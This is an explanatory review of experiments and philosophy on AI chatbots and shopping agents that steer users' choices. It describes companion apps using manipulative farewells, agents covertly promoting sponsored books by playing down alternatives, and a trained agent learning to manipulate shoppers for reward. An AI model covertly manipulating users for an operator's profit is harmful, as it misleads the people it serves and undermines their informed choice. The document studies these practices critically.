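The best evidence on how chatbots respond when a user tries to leave comes from companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with an app's character and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six popular apps. Five of the apps responded with some form of emotional manipulation, in 37% of farewells on average, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The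 sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

The researchers then had 1,161 people talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. They randomly varied the chatbot's reply and measured how long people stayed afterwards:

| The chatbot's reply | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
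| A refusal to let the person go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that it got no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the person is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that it needs the person | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

People who saw the hint stayed out of curiosity, while the other replies made some people angry enough to write back. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of those who sent at least one more message, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, as they might with a person they didn't want to offend.

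A shopping agent could use the same hint to keep a shopper from leaving for another shop, by saying, "Before you go, there's one more pair you should see." But the results may not carry over fully, because the participants had nothing to buy, and staying for another minute is a much smaller commitment than spending £100. Someone who has just chatted with a companion for 15 minutes may also feel more obliged to answer than someone asking about headphones.

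In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells made people more likely to say they would stop using an app and speak badly of it, especially when the language was needy or coercive. The hint kept people longest, and only 4% of the sampled replies to it were negative, compared with 33% for the refusal to let people go. An operator that tested its messages for time spent and complaints would probably choose the hint, even if nobody had decided to manipulate customers.

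### When advice backfires

Shoppers sometimes react to pressure by doing the opposite of what they are pushed to do. The psychologist Jack Brehm called this reactance in 1966. When something threatens people's freedom to choose, they become motivated to restore it, and the option under threat often becomes more attractive.

Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, tested this with 130 students who chose among four planned granola bars. The students first saw each bar's taste score and calories. Bar C was tastier and had fewer calories than bar B. The students then read a recommendation for or against one of these two bars, from either a health and fitness magazine or a stranger who had tried the bars in a shopping mall.

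| Advice from the magazine | Share who chose C | Satisfaction with the decision (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose C | 71% | 8.8 |
| Don't choose C | 93% | 4.7 |
| Choose B | 87% | 6.2 |
| Don't choose B | 71% | 8.1 |

When the magazine's advice contradicted what the students could see, more of them chose C, and they were less happy with their decision. The same advice from the stranger made no significant difference. The percentages are imprecise because each combination of source and advice had only about 16 students. But the students also said how many of each bar they would choose if they could have three, and on that measure the differences for the magazine were statistically significant.

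So an agent that disparages headphones B to someone who already likes them may help to sell B, especially if the shopper sees the agent as an expert. This limits how far an operator can steer shoppers. Those who are still working out what they want are less protected, since they have no firm opinion for the agent to contradict. The students also hadn't asked for advice, while someone who opens a conversation with a shopping agent usually has.

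Gentler wording might avoid the reaction. One of Zac and Gal's steering chatbots asked whether the shopper wouldn't want something "a little more premium". Everyone in that experiment was free to turn down the more expensive shirt, but people who used the steering version still spent more on average.

### Whether facts persuade more than style

The largest experiments on persuasion by chatbots suggest that an operator would do better to have its agent supply facts than to make it more charming. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK talk with language models about political issues. The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies, which included telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, offering facts and evidence, and simply being as persuasive as possible.

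The models that emphasised facts moved opinions the most, by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for the simple instruction. Appeals to moral values did worse than the simple instruction, as did deep canvassing, a technique that political campaigners use in conversations with voters. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the conversation to the person added only about 0.4 points.

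Conlon and Schwardmann's results also suggest this, since their participants moved further from their initial leaning when the chatbot stated more facts. But people in both experiments were weighing arguments. Shoppers choose headphones partly by imagining how they will feel and sound, and enthusiasm might matter more there. Political opinions may also be firmer than a preference between two pairs the shopper has never tried.

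Using many figures also makes a reply sound expert, and people may respond to that impression as well as to the content. The claims need not be accurate to persuade. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to emphasise facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. False claims were not especially persuasive in themselves, as another model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. The errors seem to have come from producing so many claims.

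A shopper would struggle to catch such errors. In Zheng and colleagues' pilot, only one person in 21 noticed a factual error in a recommendation. An agent might steer people even in a neutral tone, by giving eight facts in favour of headphones A and two in favour of B. Even if all ten were true, the shopper would learn far more about A's strengths than B's.

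## Experiments with agents instructed to promote products

An operator can tell its agent to promote a particular product without specifying how. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured how well this works on 2,012 people in the US who regularly read eBooks.

Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle books and picked one to receive for free. A fifth of the books they saw, chosen at random, were sponsored. Sponsored books therefore matched people's requests as well as other books did on average, and people choosing without influence would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

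Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others talked to an agent that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one usually first. The agent ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 235B or Gemini 3 Pro. There were four versions:

- **Placement:** the agent showed each book with its neutral catalogue description.
- **Persuasion:** the agent wrote its own descriptions, with instructions to nudge people strongly towards the sponsored book.
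- **Labelled persuasion:** the agent did the same, but participants read a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
- **Concealed persuasion:** the agent had to persuade people without their noticing, and keep its descriptions similar in length.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
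| Placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of books a person identified as favoured that were actually sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero, and the low scores mostly reflect these people. Among those who noticed bias in the persuasion version, accuracy was 80%.

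Replacing the search page with a chat made little difference by itself (22.4% versus 26.8%, not statistically significant). Instructing the models to persuade more than doubled the selection rate. With all five models, people chose sponsored books far more often than chance would predict, from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5. With only about 80 people per model, the differences between models could be due to chance.

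The logit model used earlier puts these effects on one scale. If all five books appeal equally to a shopper and promotion adds a bonus of b points to one of them, the chance that the shopper picks it is:

exp(b) / (exp(b) + 4)

Solving for b gives a bonus of about 0.4 points for placement, 1.0 for concealed persuasion and 1.8 for ordinary persuasion. Headphones A trail headphones B by 1.33 points at equal weights. If the same bonuses applied to headphones A, placement would raise their chance of being chosen from 21% to 28%, and ordinary persuasion would raise it to 62%.

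Labels lowered the selection rate by a statistically insignificant 5.7 points. They may still have an effect, since the data are compatible with anything from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise. The comparison also isn't strictly randomised, because the labelled and concealed versions ran as a separate study in February 2026, about two weeks after the others. More than half of the people who had a warning and saw the labels still chose a sponsored book.

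Concealment reduced the operator's sales by about 20 points, but people were not significantly more likely to report bias than when the agent only placed the sponsored book first. An operator worried about its reputation might accept the lower sales.

### How the agents made their case

Salvi and colleagues sorted the agents' tactics into eleven types and used three language models to find them in 1,207 conversations. They then checked which tactics were associated with people choosing a sponsored book. In the table, the middle column covers the ordinary persuasion version. The last column shows an estimate of how much more often people chose a sponsored book when the agent used the tactic as unevenly as possible than when it used the tactic equally for all books.

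| Tactic | How unevenly the agents used it | Associated rise in sponsored choices |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional praise | 96 points more for sponsored books | Not significant |
| Linking the book to the person's stated tastes | 65 points more for sponsored books | 12 points |
| Flattering claims about the book's reception that the catalogue couldn't confirm | 43 points more for sponsored books | Not significant |
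| Citing popularity as a reason to read | 33 points more for sponsored books | Not significant |
| Caveats and warnings | 55 points more for other books | 21 points |
| Flat, minimal descriptions | 42 points more for other books | 19 points |

Playing down the alternatives predicted success better than praising the sponsored book. Claims that contradicted the catalogue were rare, and only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books. The agents' descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average and used less analytical language. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, emphasising facts worked best.

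These associations don't show that caveats cause sales, because the models chose their tactics in response to each conversation. Suppose a shopper asks for a short, funny novel, and the catalogue returns one and four long, bleak ones. The agent might honestly warn that the four don't fit, but the shopper would have avoided them anyway. If the funny novel happens to be sponsored, the analysis links these caveats to a sponsored choice they didn't cause.

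The weak result for praise is also hard to interpret because the agents praised the sponsored book in nearly every conversation, leaving few without praise for comparison. When the researchers added measures of language such as word count to the analysis, no single tactic remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Randomly assigning some agents only to praise the sponsored book and others only to play down the other books would give a clearer answer.

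The concealed version provides somewhat better evidence because the researchers changed the agents' instructions. Those agents described other books flatly only 8 percentage points more often than sponsored books, and used just 29 more words to describe sponsored books. Differences in tactics and language statistically accounted for over 90% of the gap in sales between the two versions. This estimate still relies on the same associations, but it fits the idea that shoppers tend to favor the product they learn most about.

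### Whether people wanted the books they chose

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about, and let them decide again.

| | Kept the book at first | Kept it after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Placement | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% |
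| Labelled persuasion | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% |

If the agents had talked people into books they didn't want, more of those people should have taken the dollar. None of the differences in the first column was significant. The explanation lowered the share who kept their book by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion version, but hardly changed it among people who had used search.

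Salvi and colleagues conclude that the agents created genuine conviction. Even after the explanation, people in the persuasion version kept their books about as often as people who had searched. They were also about as confident that the book suited them, and about as likely to say they would read it within a month. The agent's praise may have made them curious about the book, as a friend's would.

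But the stakes may have been too low to reveal regret. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had picked. When the researchers offered $2 in a pilot, nearly everyone took the money. Most participants apparently didn't care much about their book, whether or not the agent had tried to persuade them.

The test also compared the book with a dollar, not with the book the person would otherwise have chosen. Someone who valued the sponsored book at $2 and another at $5 would keep the sponsored one rather than take the dollar, even though the agent had steered them to a book worth $3 less to them. Letting people swap their book for another they had seen would have been a more direct test.

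The average over all participants could also hide some regret. Compared with search, persuasion changed the choices of roughly 39 in 100 people. If those people had become 10 percentage points less likely to keep their book, the overall rate would have fallen by only about 4 points. The experiment couldn't rule out a fall of that size.

The drop after the explanation is some evidence of regret, but it has other possible causes. The share who kept their book also fell by 3 points in the placement version, where the agent hadn't praised anything, and by 5 points in the labelled version, where people already knew about the sponsorship. Some participants may have been reacting to learning that they had been in a study of manipulation, rather than reconsidering the book.

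The results make it unlikely that the agents left many people with books they actively disliked, but they don't show whether people would have been happier with a different one. The sponsored book was picked at random from five that matched the request, so most people probably lost little by following the agent's advice. An agent told to promote a retailer's most profitable headphones could steer people to a much worse match.

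### Whether shoppers notice, and whether noticing protects them

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier and simpler test. In January 2024, 528 people in the UK spent up to ten minutes asking a GPT-4 chatbot about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. They then said which one they would want to buy, but did not buy it. The chatbot was instructed to favour one novel subtly, but not to lie.

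Reversing which novel the chatbot favoured changed about 36% of choices. That figure comes from comparing two opposite pushes, so a push in one direction presumably changed fewer choices. The 39-point difference between persuasion and search in the larger experiment is therefore probably the stronger effect, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

An agent can use a person's stated tastes to promote a product that doesn't match them. In one conversation, a participant said they liked fantasy and crime novels, but the chatbot was promoting *Norwegian Wood*, which is neither. It said that a fantasy reader might prefer *Kafka on the Shore*, then suggested that a realistic novel could be a refreshing change. When the participant said they were open to new things, the chatbot praised their adventurous spirit and recommended *Norwegian Wood* again.

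In this experiment, 61% of participants noticed the steering, and nearly all of them knew which novel the chatbot favoured. In the persuasion version of the larger experiment, only 22% reported bias. Werner's participants had some advantages in detecting steering, since they knew from the start that the chatbot served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, had only two books to compare, and could earn £2 for answering correctly.

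The wording of the question probably mattered too. Werner and colleagues asked whether the chatbot was trying to influence people's choices, while Salvi and colleagues asked whether people had noticed any "bias" in the recommendations. Someone could see a "Sponsored" label and still consider the advice fair, which may be why only 40% of people in the labelled version reported bias. This suggests that more people knew something was being promoted than the detection figures show.

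The chatbot's push had a significant effect even on participants who had recognised it, and there was only weak evidence that it had a larger effect on the others.

#### Advertising inside ordinary answers

People may find promotion harder to recognise when they aren't shopping. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and writing stories. For some participants, the chatbot worked relevant products into its answers, with or without a small "Sponsored" link in the corner.

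Between 67% and 88% of people who received advertising noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant thought the chatbot was "just giving suggestions." About half of those who were given the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and only a handful clicked it. More people asked the chatbot about the advertising or told it to stop.

In a study by Tang and colleagues, participants rated answers with unlabelled advertising as more credible and helpful than answers without advertising. Those who saw labelled advertising trusted the chatbot less and found it more intrusive. An operator that relied on user ratings could conclude that its customers prefer unlabelled advertising. However, the study had only about 30 people in each of its six groups, and it measured opinions rather than purchases.

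In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of chatbot answers that differed only in where the same advertisement appeared. Labelling the advertisement shifted people's preferences towards placing it at the end. In general, people liked an answer less when its advertisement was easier to see, which gives operators a reason to make advertising inconspicuous.

#### What a warning would need to say

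Two further experiments tested warnings in conversations unrelated to shopping, with different results. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot that took their side. A banner warning them about this changed how they saw the chatbot, but not how much it influenced them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive about public policy.

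People in a dispute want to hear that they are right, so they have little reason to discount a chatbot that agrees with them. This may be one reason for the difference. In the policy experiment, 79% of the people who got the disclosure remembered it afterwards, so most had read it. A notice about persuasive intent also describes the chatbot's aim, while a "Sponsored" label describes only a product.

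The analysis of tactics suggests another problem with product labels. If agents sell a sponsored book partly by playing down the others, shoppers most need a warning next to the descriptions of the other books, but the label appears on the sponsored one. Shoppers who discount the praise for the labelled book may still believe the caveats about the rest. A warning that the agent may also play down other products might work better, but none of these experiments tested one.

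### Eight weeks of covert persuasion and one open conversation

A large field experiment on political views found a much smaller effect from covert persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally.

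Eight weeks of this changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero. Opinion on a broader three-question measure moved by 0.034 standard deviations, which was just statistically significant. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the eight weeks and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which changed support by 21 percentage points and the broader measure by 0.36 standard deviations.

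The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to argue its position. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants in that group never saw it do so, even though the researchers chose a subject related to jobs and money. Partway through, they tried to create more openings by putting an economics story in the chatbot's news digest and suggesting economic topics on its home page.

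The rarity of the arguments only partly explains the small effect. Among people who encountered them because of the instruction, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. When the covert chatbot raised basic income, it devoted a median of 54 words to the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A passing remark during a chat about household bills may not be very persuasive.

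A shopping agent has neither problem. The shopper has asked about headphones, so the agent can promote a pair in every conversation and describe it at length. The shopper also usually chooses straight away from products the agent has selected, whereas Velez's participants had to remember an argument until they answered a survey and could draw on everything else they knew about the subject.

The political chatbot argued against views people already held, while most book buyers presumably had no opinion of the sponsored book until the agent described it. Moving someone from one suitable novel to another should be easier than changing their mind about government policy. Because the two experiments measured different things, we can't tell from the 21 points whether chatbots are better at selling books than at changing political opinions.

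The results for covert persuasion apply more directly to a general assistant that slips brands into conversations about other things, as Tang's chatbot did. An assistant that occasionally mentions a brand of headphones to someone planning a train journey may have little effect. If that person then asks which headphones to buy, the conversation becomes much more like those where persuasion worked.

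Open persuasion worked even though participants recognised it. They rated the openly persuasive chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them than a chatbot that discussed autumn with the other participants. Together with Werner's experiment and the labelled bookshop, this suggests that an agent doesn't need to hide its aim to be effective.

Covert persuasion also had a small downside for the operator. People in the covert persuasion group used the chatbot about as much as the others, but they were slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues suggest that such reactions could drive customers away. A retailer might lose fewer customers, because people expect a shop to promote its products and may have other reasons to keep buying there.

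### Expensive purchases, repeat customers and matched sponsors

None of these experiments tested people spending a lot of their own money. Participants in the bookshop paid nothing, and those in Werner's experiment only said what they would buy. Zac and Gal's experiment came closer, but the budget was only €15. Someone buying a £200 pair of headphones has more reason to question an agent's advice. But they may know less about headphones than a regular reader knows about novels, which would make them easier to steer.

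Real shoppers can also check other sources. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to search the web for more information about the books, so the agent was almost their only source. In Iannelli and Ai's browsing data, people often searched the web between an AI recommendation and a visit to the store. An agent's unfair caveats about headphones B would probably have less effect on someone who then read independent reviews.

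Each shopping experiment covered only one session. Over months of use, a person might discover that the books an agent praises aren't particularly good and start to trust its praise less. Or a run of good recommendations for cheap items could make them trust it with an expensive one. The political experiment lasted long enough to observe some changes in trust, but its participants never had to use something they had bought.

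Finally, the bookshop promoted books at random, while a real advertiser would pay to reach the people most likely to buy. Salvi and colleagues expect such targeting to make promotion more effective, because the agent could give better reasons for choosing the product. Targeting could also make promotion less harmful, since a commuter who sees an advertisement for noise-cancelling headphones may well want them. But advertisers could also target the shoppers who are easiest to persuade, and these may not be the ones the product suits best.

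## What separates clarification, persuasion and manipulation

Suppose a shopper starts a conversation caring mostly about price, answers a few questions about sound, and buys the more expensive headphones. The agent has changed what they wanted, but it hasn't necessarily wronged them. People form some preferences while choosing, so the shopper may have had no settled view for the agent to override. The agent may also have changed their mind much as a well-informed friend would, by explaining that cheap headphones can leak sound into a quiet train carriage.

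Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reject some researchers' view that any significant change in preference is manipulation. They argue that people also change without being manipulated, and that many changes are good for them. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, add that a model rewarded for keeping people's views the same might stop them from changing their minds when they want to.

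An operator can't justify all steering by pointing out that its agent has to ask about something first and put some product at the top. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle answers a similar argument with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Likewise, having to ask some question first doesn't justify choosing one to sell the pair with the higher margin.

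If the agent wronged the shopper, the wrong must lie in how it changed their preference. Clarification helps a shopper work out what they want, and persuasion gives them reasons they can weigh. Coercion leaves them only one acceptable option. Manipulation is harder to define, and philosophers have proposed several competing accounts.

### Four accounts of manipulation

#### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, in which the manipulator intentionally influences someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide, such as a cognitive bias or a particular fear. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. On this view, manipulation undermines autonomy because it can lead people to pursue ends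 they haven't chosen or to act for reasons that aren't their own.

For example, an advertisement on a health website that gives a doctor's contact details simply informs people who are looking for one. Susser and colleagues would call the advertisement manipulative if the doctor were a psychiatrist and the advertiser targeted people it suspected of having depression, at the times of day when they felt worst.

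Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that people can be manipulated even when they see it happening. He imagines an online marketing expert who sees more and more ads for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows exactly how and why advertisers are targeting her, yet she begins to doubt whether she should stay childless. He also finds it odd that, under the definition, a car salesperson who plays on a buyer's pride has not manipulated the buyer if the buyer sees through it, even though the salesperson behaves just as they would with a less alert customer.

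Susser and colleagues would say that the salesperson attempted manipulation and failed, because people who know about an influence can take it into account. The experiments with shopping agents give some reason to doubt this, since promotion still worked on people who knew about it. A defender of their view could answer that these people knew about the promotion but not the tactics, such as playing down the other books, so part of the influence was still hidden.

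The link between manipulation and reduced autonomy is also disputed. Klenk and Hancock, in *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019), argue that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous. If they are right, researchers have to test whether a particular technology reduces autonomy and can't infer it from the definition of manipulation.

#### Faulty beliefs, attention and emotions

In Noggle's account, first set out in 1996, a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of one of three ideals: beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is most relevant to the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. An agent could do this without lying, for example by getting a shopper to focus on sound quality when comfort will matter more to them.

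Pressure is a problem for this account, because someone who buys headphones to stop an agent's nagging may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions. In 2025 Noggle extended the account by arguing that pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is also a mistake. That fits some users of the companion apps, who repeated that they wanted to leave and stayed anyway. But others may have decided that being polite was worth another minute, and it's hard to see what mistake they made.

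Preference construction also makes it hard to say that a shopper paid too much attention to sound, because the shopper may have had no settled view of how much sound mattered. Noggle's 1996 version avoids this problem by using the manipulator's own standard, so it matters only whether the operator believes that sound is as important as its question implies. But an operator that picks its questions by profit margin may have no opinion about how important sound is.

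#### Too little reflection

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. By this definition, subliminal advertising is clearly manipulative and a road sign warning of deer clearly isn't. He considers it a borderline case when a company redesigns a website to attract customers to its most expensive products. He also discusses a case close to the one-attribute question, in which a seller draws attention to a real feature but makes it seem far more important than it is.

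Klenk objects to Sunstein's definition because people often choose without reflecting, and rightly so. Someone who picks the blue headphones because they like blue hasn't deliberated much, and an agent that shows them a nice picture of the blue pair hardly wrongs them. Sunstein acknowledges the philosopher Anne Barnhill's related point that trying to change a properly automatic judgement, such as a liking for a food, might be manipulative even though the judgement never called for deliberation. He accepts that his definition may not cover every case.

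He deliberately leaves "sufficiently" vague. How much reflection is enough depends on the choice, and £200 headphones presumably call for more than a packet of batteries. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) defines manipulation slightly differently, as failing to respect the capacity for reflective choice. This may suit the blue headphones better, because an agent can respect someone's ability to deliberate without making them use it.

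#### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk's own definition depends on how the influencer chooses a method. A manipulator wants someone to do something and does not care whether the method reveals any reasons that person may have to do it. Suppose an operator has its agent ask shoppers about sound because it earns more on headphones A, and would do so even if the question didn't help them see whether A suits them. By this definition, the operator is manipulating shoppers, even if sound matters a lot to them.

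An operator that sincerely believes in its product can still be manipulative. It might think that most people have good reasons to buy A but not care whether its agent's questions reveal those reasons.

One objection is that most ordinary selling would count as manipulation on Klenk's account. Klenk accepts this, but replies that manipulation in his sense isn't always wrong. Parents often get young children to do things without explaining why, and he suspects that this is usually fine. His reply is consistent, but if a catchy jingle and a one-sided warning are both manipulative, we still need a way to determine which of them wrongs the customer. Sunstein, in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, recommends asking separately what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might still be justified.

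### Whether an agent without clear intentions can manipulate

If an operator writes "ask only about sound" in the agent's instructions, the intention is the operator's. But the operator could instead train the agent to maximise sales and let it learn which questions increase them. The agent might then learn to exploit the inclusion effect without anyone having decided that it should.

Philosophers disagree about how much intention manipulation requires, even between people. Marcia Baron thinks wanting to get one's way and being reckless about how one does it is enough. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who show her too little attention. The gifts seem designed to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend that. If Manne is right that this is manipulative, manipulation doesn't require a conscious plan.

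In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle lists several ways to think about manipulation by technology. We could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and deny that algorithms manipulate. We could also say that they manipulate only in a looser sense, or hold designers responsible for not taking enough care. Carroll and colleagues take a more practical approach. They break manipulation down into incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and define these criteria without requiring an AI system to have a mind.

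A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for this by drawing a diagram of what affects what, and checking for a path from the system's action to its reward that passes through the person's state of mind:

question → shopper's attribute weights → purchase → reward

An agent rewarded for selling A can increase its reward by changing what the shopper wants, and so can an agent rewarded for how well the purchase fits the preference weights the shopper ends up with. Carroll and colleagues describe one way to hide this incentive from the system, by having it plan as if it couldn't affect certain parts of a person's state. The question-selection method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues does something similar by treating the user's intent as fixed. The agent then has no reason to try to change what shoppers want, although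 it could still do so by accident.

Systems don't always act on their incentives, so intent is a separate criterion. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Suppose an agent trained for profit asks mostly about sound. If we made B the more profitable pair and retrained the agent, a switch to asking about battery life would be good evidence that it chooses questions for their effect on profit. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses the same notion of intent to distinguish systematic influence from influence that arises by chance, such as when an agent is still trying out questions at random.

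Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It's unclear which facts people need to know for an influence not to be covert. A shopper may know that an AI is giving advice but not how it ranks products, or may know both but not how its developer trained it. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some covertness. In their view, people who are aware of an influence have been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. But Klenk's marketing expert doesn't fit either description, since she hasn't agreed to anything and nobody has taken away her options.

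To decide whether an agent has harmed a shopper, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The shopper might have used an ordinary search page, a rival's agent or a physical shop. The same purchase might leave them worse off than if they had used an impartial agent, but better off than if they had searched alone. Carroll and colleagues face the same problem with recommender systems and conclude that the choice of comparison always involves a value judgement.

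The agent trained on sales seems able to meet all four criteria, which is a good reason to treat its behavior as manipulation even if it has no intentions in the human sense. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for how their systems behave.

Klenk raised the more radical possibility that machines can't avoid manipulating people. He argued that most AI systems couldn't understand causes, so they could hardly aim to reveal reasons. This argument was more convincing when the typical system predicted clicks. A current language model can explain why a train commuter might want noise cancelling, but we would still need to know whether the agent asks its questions to bring out such reasons.

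### Standards for helping people form a preference

An agent could avoid manipulation and still be bad at helping people decide. In 1999 Payne, Bettman and Schkade proposed a "building code" for measuring preferences. They argued that if people construct a preference while it is being measured, we should judge it by how well it was constructed, since there may be no earlier preference to check it against. In a good measurement, people look at the choice from more than one angle, consider what matters to them, and face the trade-offs. Their answers should respond to relevant differences but not to irrelevant ones.

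An agent that followed this code would mention comfort, battery life and price along with sound before asking which matters most. It would also ask about trade-offs in both directions, since a shopper may favour whichever pair the question starts from. If the two answers conflicted, it would tell the shopper that they seem close to undecided instead of just recording the first answer.

However, this requires asking more questions, which can tire shoppers and may lead them to check the recommendation less carefully. The full code therefore makes sense for headphones that someone will wear for years, but probably not for batteries.

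Another approach is to compare an agent's influence with that of a process people already consider fair. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as the comparison. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens give their views on some policies, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the policies in small groups, question competing experts, and then give their views again. People who disagree about a policy can still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

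In one study, 4,088 people in the US each talked to one of six language models. Most discussed policies from a set of 65 that earlier deliberative polls had covered, while a control group talked about travel. Discussing the policies tended to move opinions in the same direction as the polls had, while talking about travel did not. But on US political issues, the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas it hardly changed after the chatbot conversations.

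A developer could build a shopping version by letting one group try several pairs of headphones, read balanced information and talk to owners who disagree. If this group came to care more about comfort while an agent's customers came to care more about sound, the developer would have reason to investigate. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that such a divergence is especially concerning if it benefits the company that made the model.

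Passing such a test wouldn't show that an agent isn't manipulative. Kroner Dale and colleagues warn that a model could move people in the right direction with bad arguments or by presenting only one side, and they don't want developers to train models to match the polls. The test also compares averages, so an agent could push half its customers too far towards sound and the other half too far towards comfort, and still match the benchmark. This matters more for headphones than for policies, because shoppers don't have to agree on one pair.

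### The four accounts applied to four shopping cases

The table applies each definition to four things a shopping agent might do. Headphones A are the sponsored pair and have the higher margin, and every caveat in the last case is true. The verdicts are extrapolations, since the philosophers did not write about these cases.

| What the agent does | Hidden influence | Faulty beliefs, attention or emotions | Too little reflection | Carelessness about reasons |
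|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks only about sound, where A wins | Yes, if shoppers can't easily see the effect | Yes, if sound gets more attention than it deserves | Probably | Yes, if margin decided the question |
| Lists A first with a "Sponsored" label | Unclear | Not if shoppers understand the label | Probably not | Yes, if payment alone decided the order |
| Uses the same warm tone for every pair | Probably not | Only if the warmth oversells the products | Probably not | Depends on why the operator chose it |
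| Gives caveats only for unsponsored pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The one-sided caveats are wrong under all four accounts. Shoppers can't easily notice drawbacks that the agent leaves out, so they are likely to conclude that A has fewer than it does. Carroll and colleagues similarly describe misleading someone with the truth by telling them about recent plane crashes to keep them off a plane. Even shoppers who think hard about what the agent tells them are working from lopsided information.

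The verdict would change if the agent gave caveats about B only because B was a poor match, and would have given the same caveats about A if A had matched as poorly. The objection is that sponsorship, rather than fit, decides which product gets the caveats.

Most of the accounts also give reasons to call the question about sound manipulative, but they require different evidence. For Klenk, a leaked instruction to ask about high-margin features would be enough, but it wouldn't be enough for Noggle if the shopper were a musician, because sound might then deserve all the attention it got. Susser and colleagues would want to know whether shoppers could easily work out how the question was influencing them.

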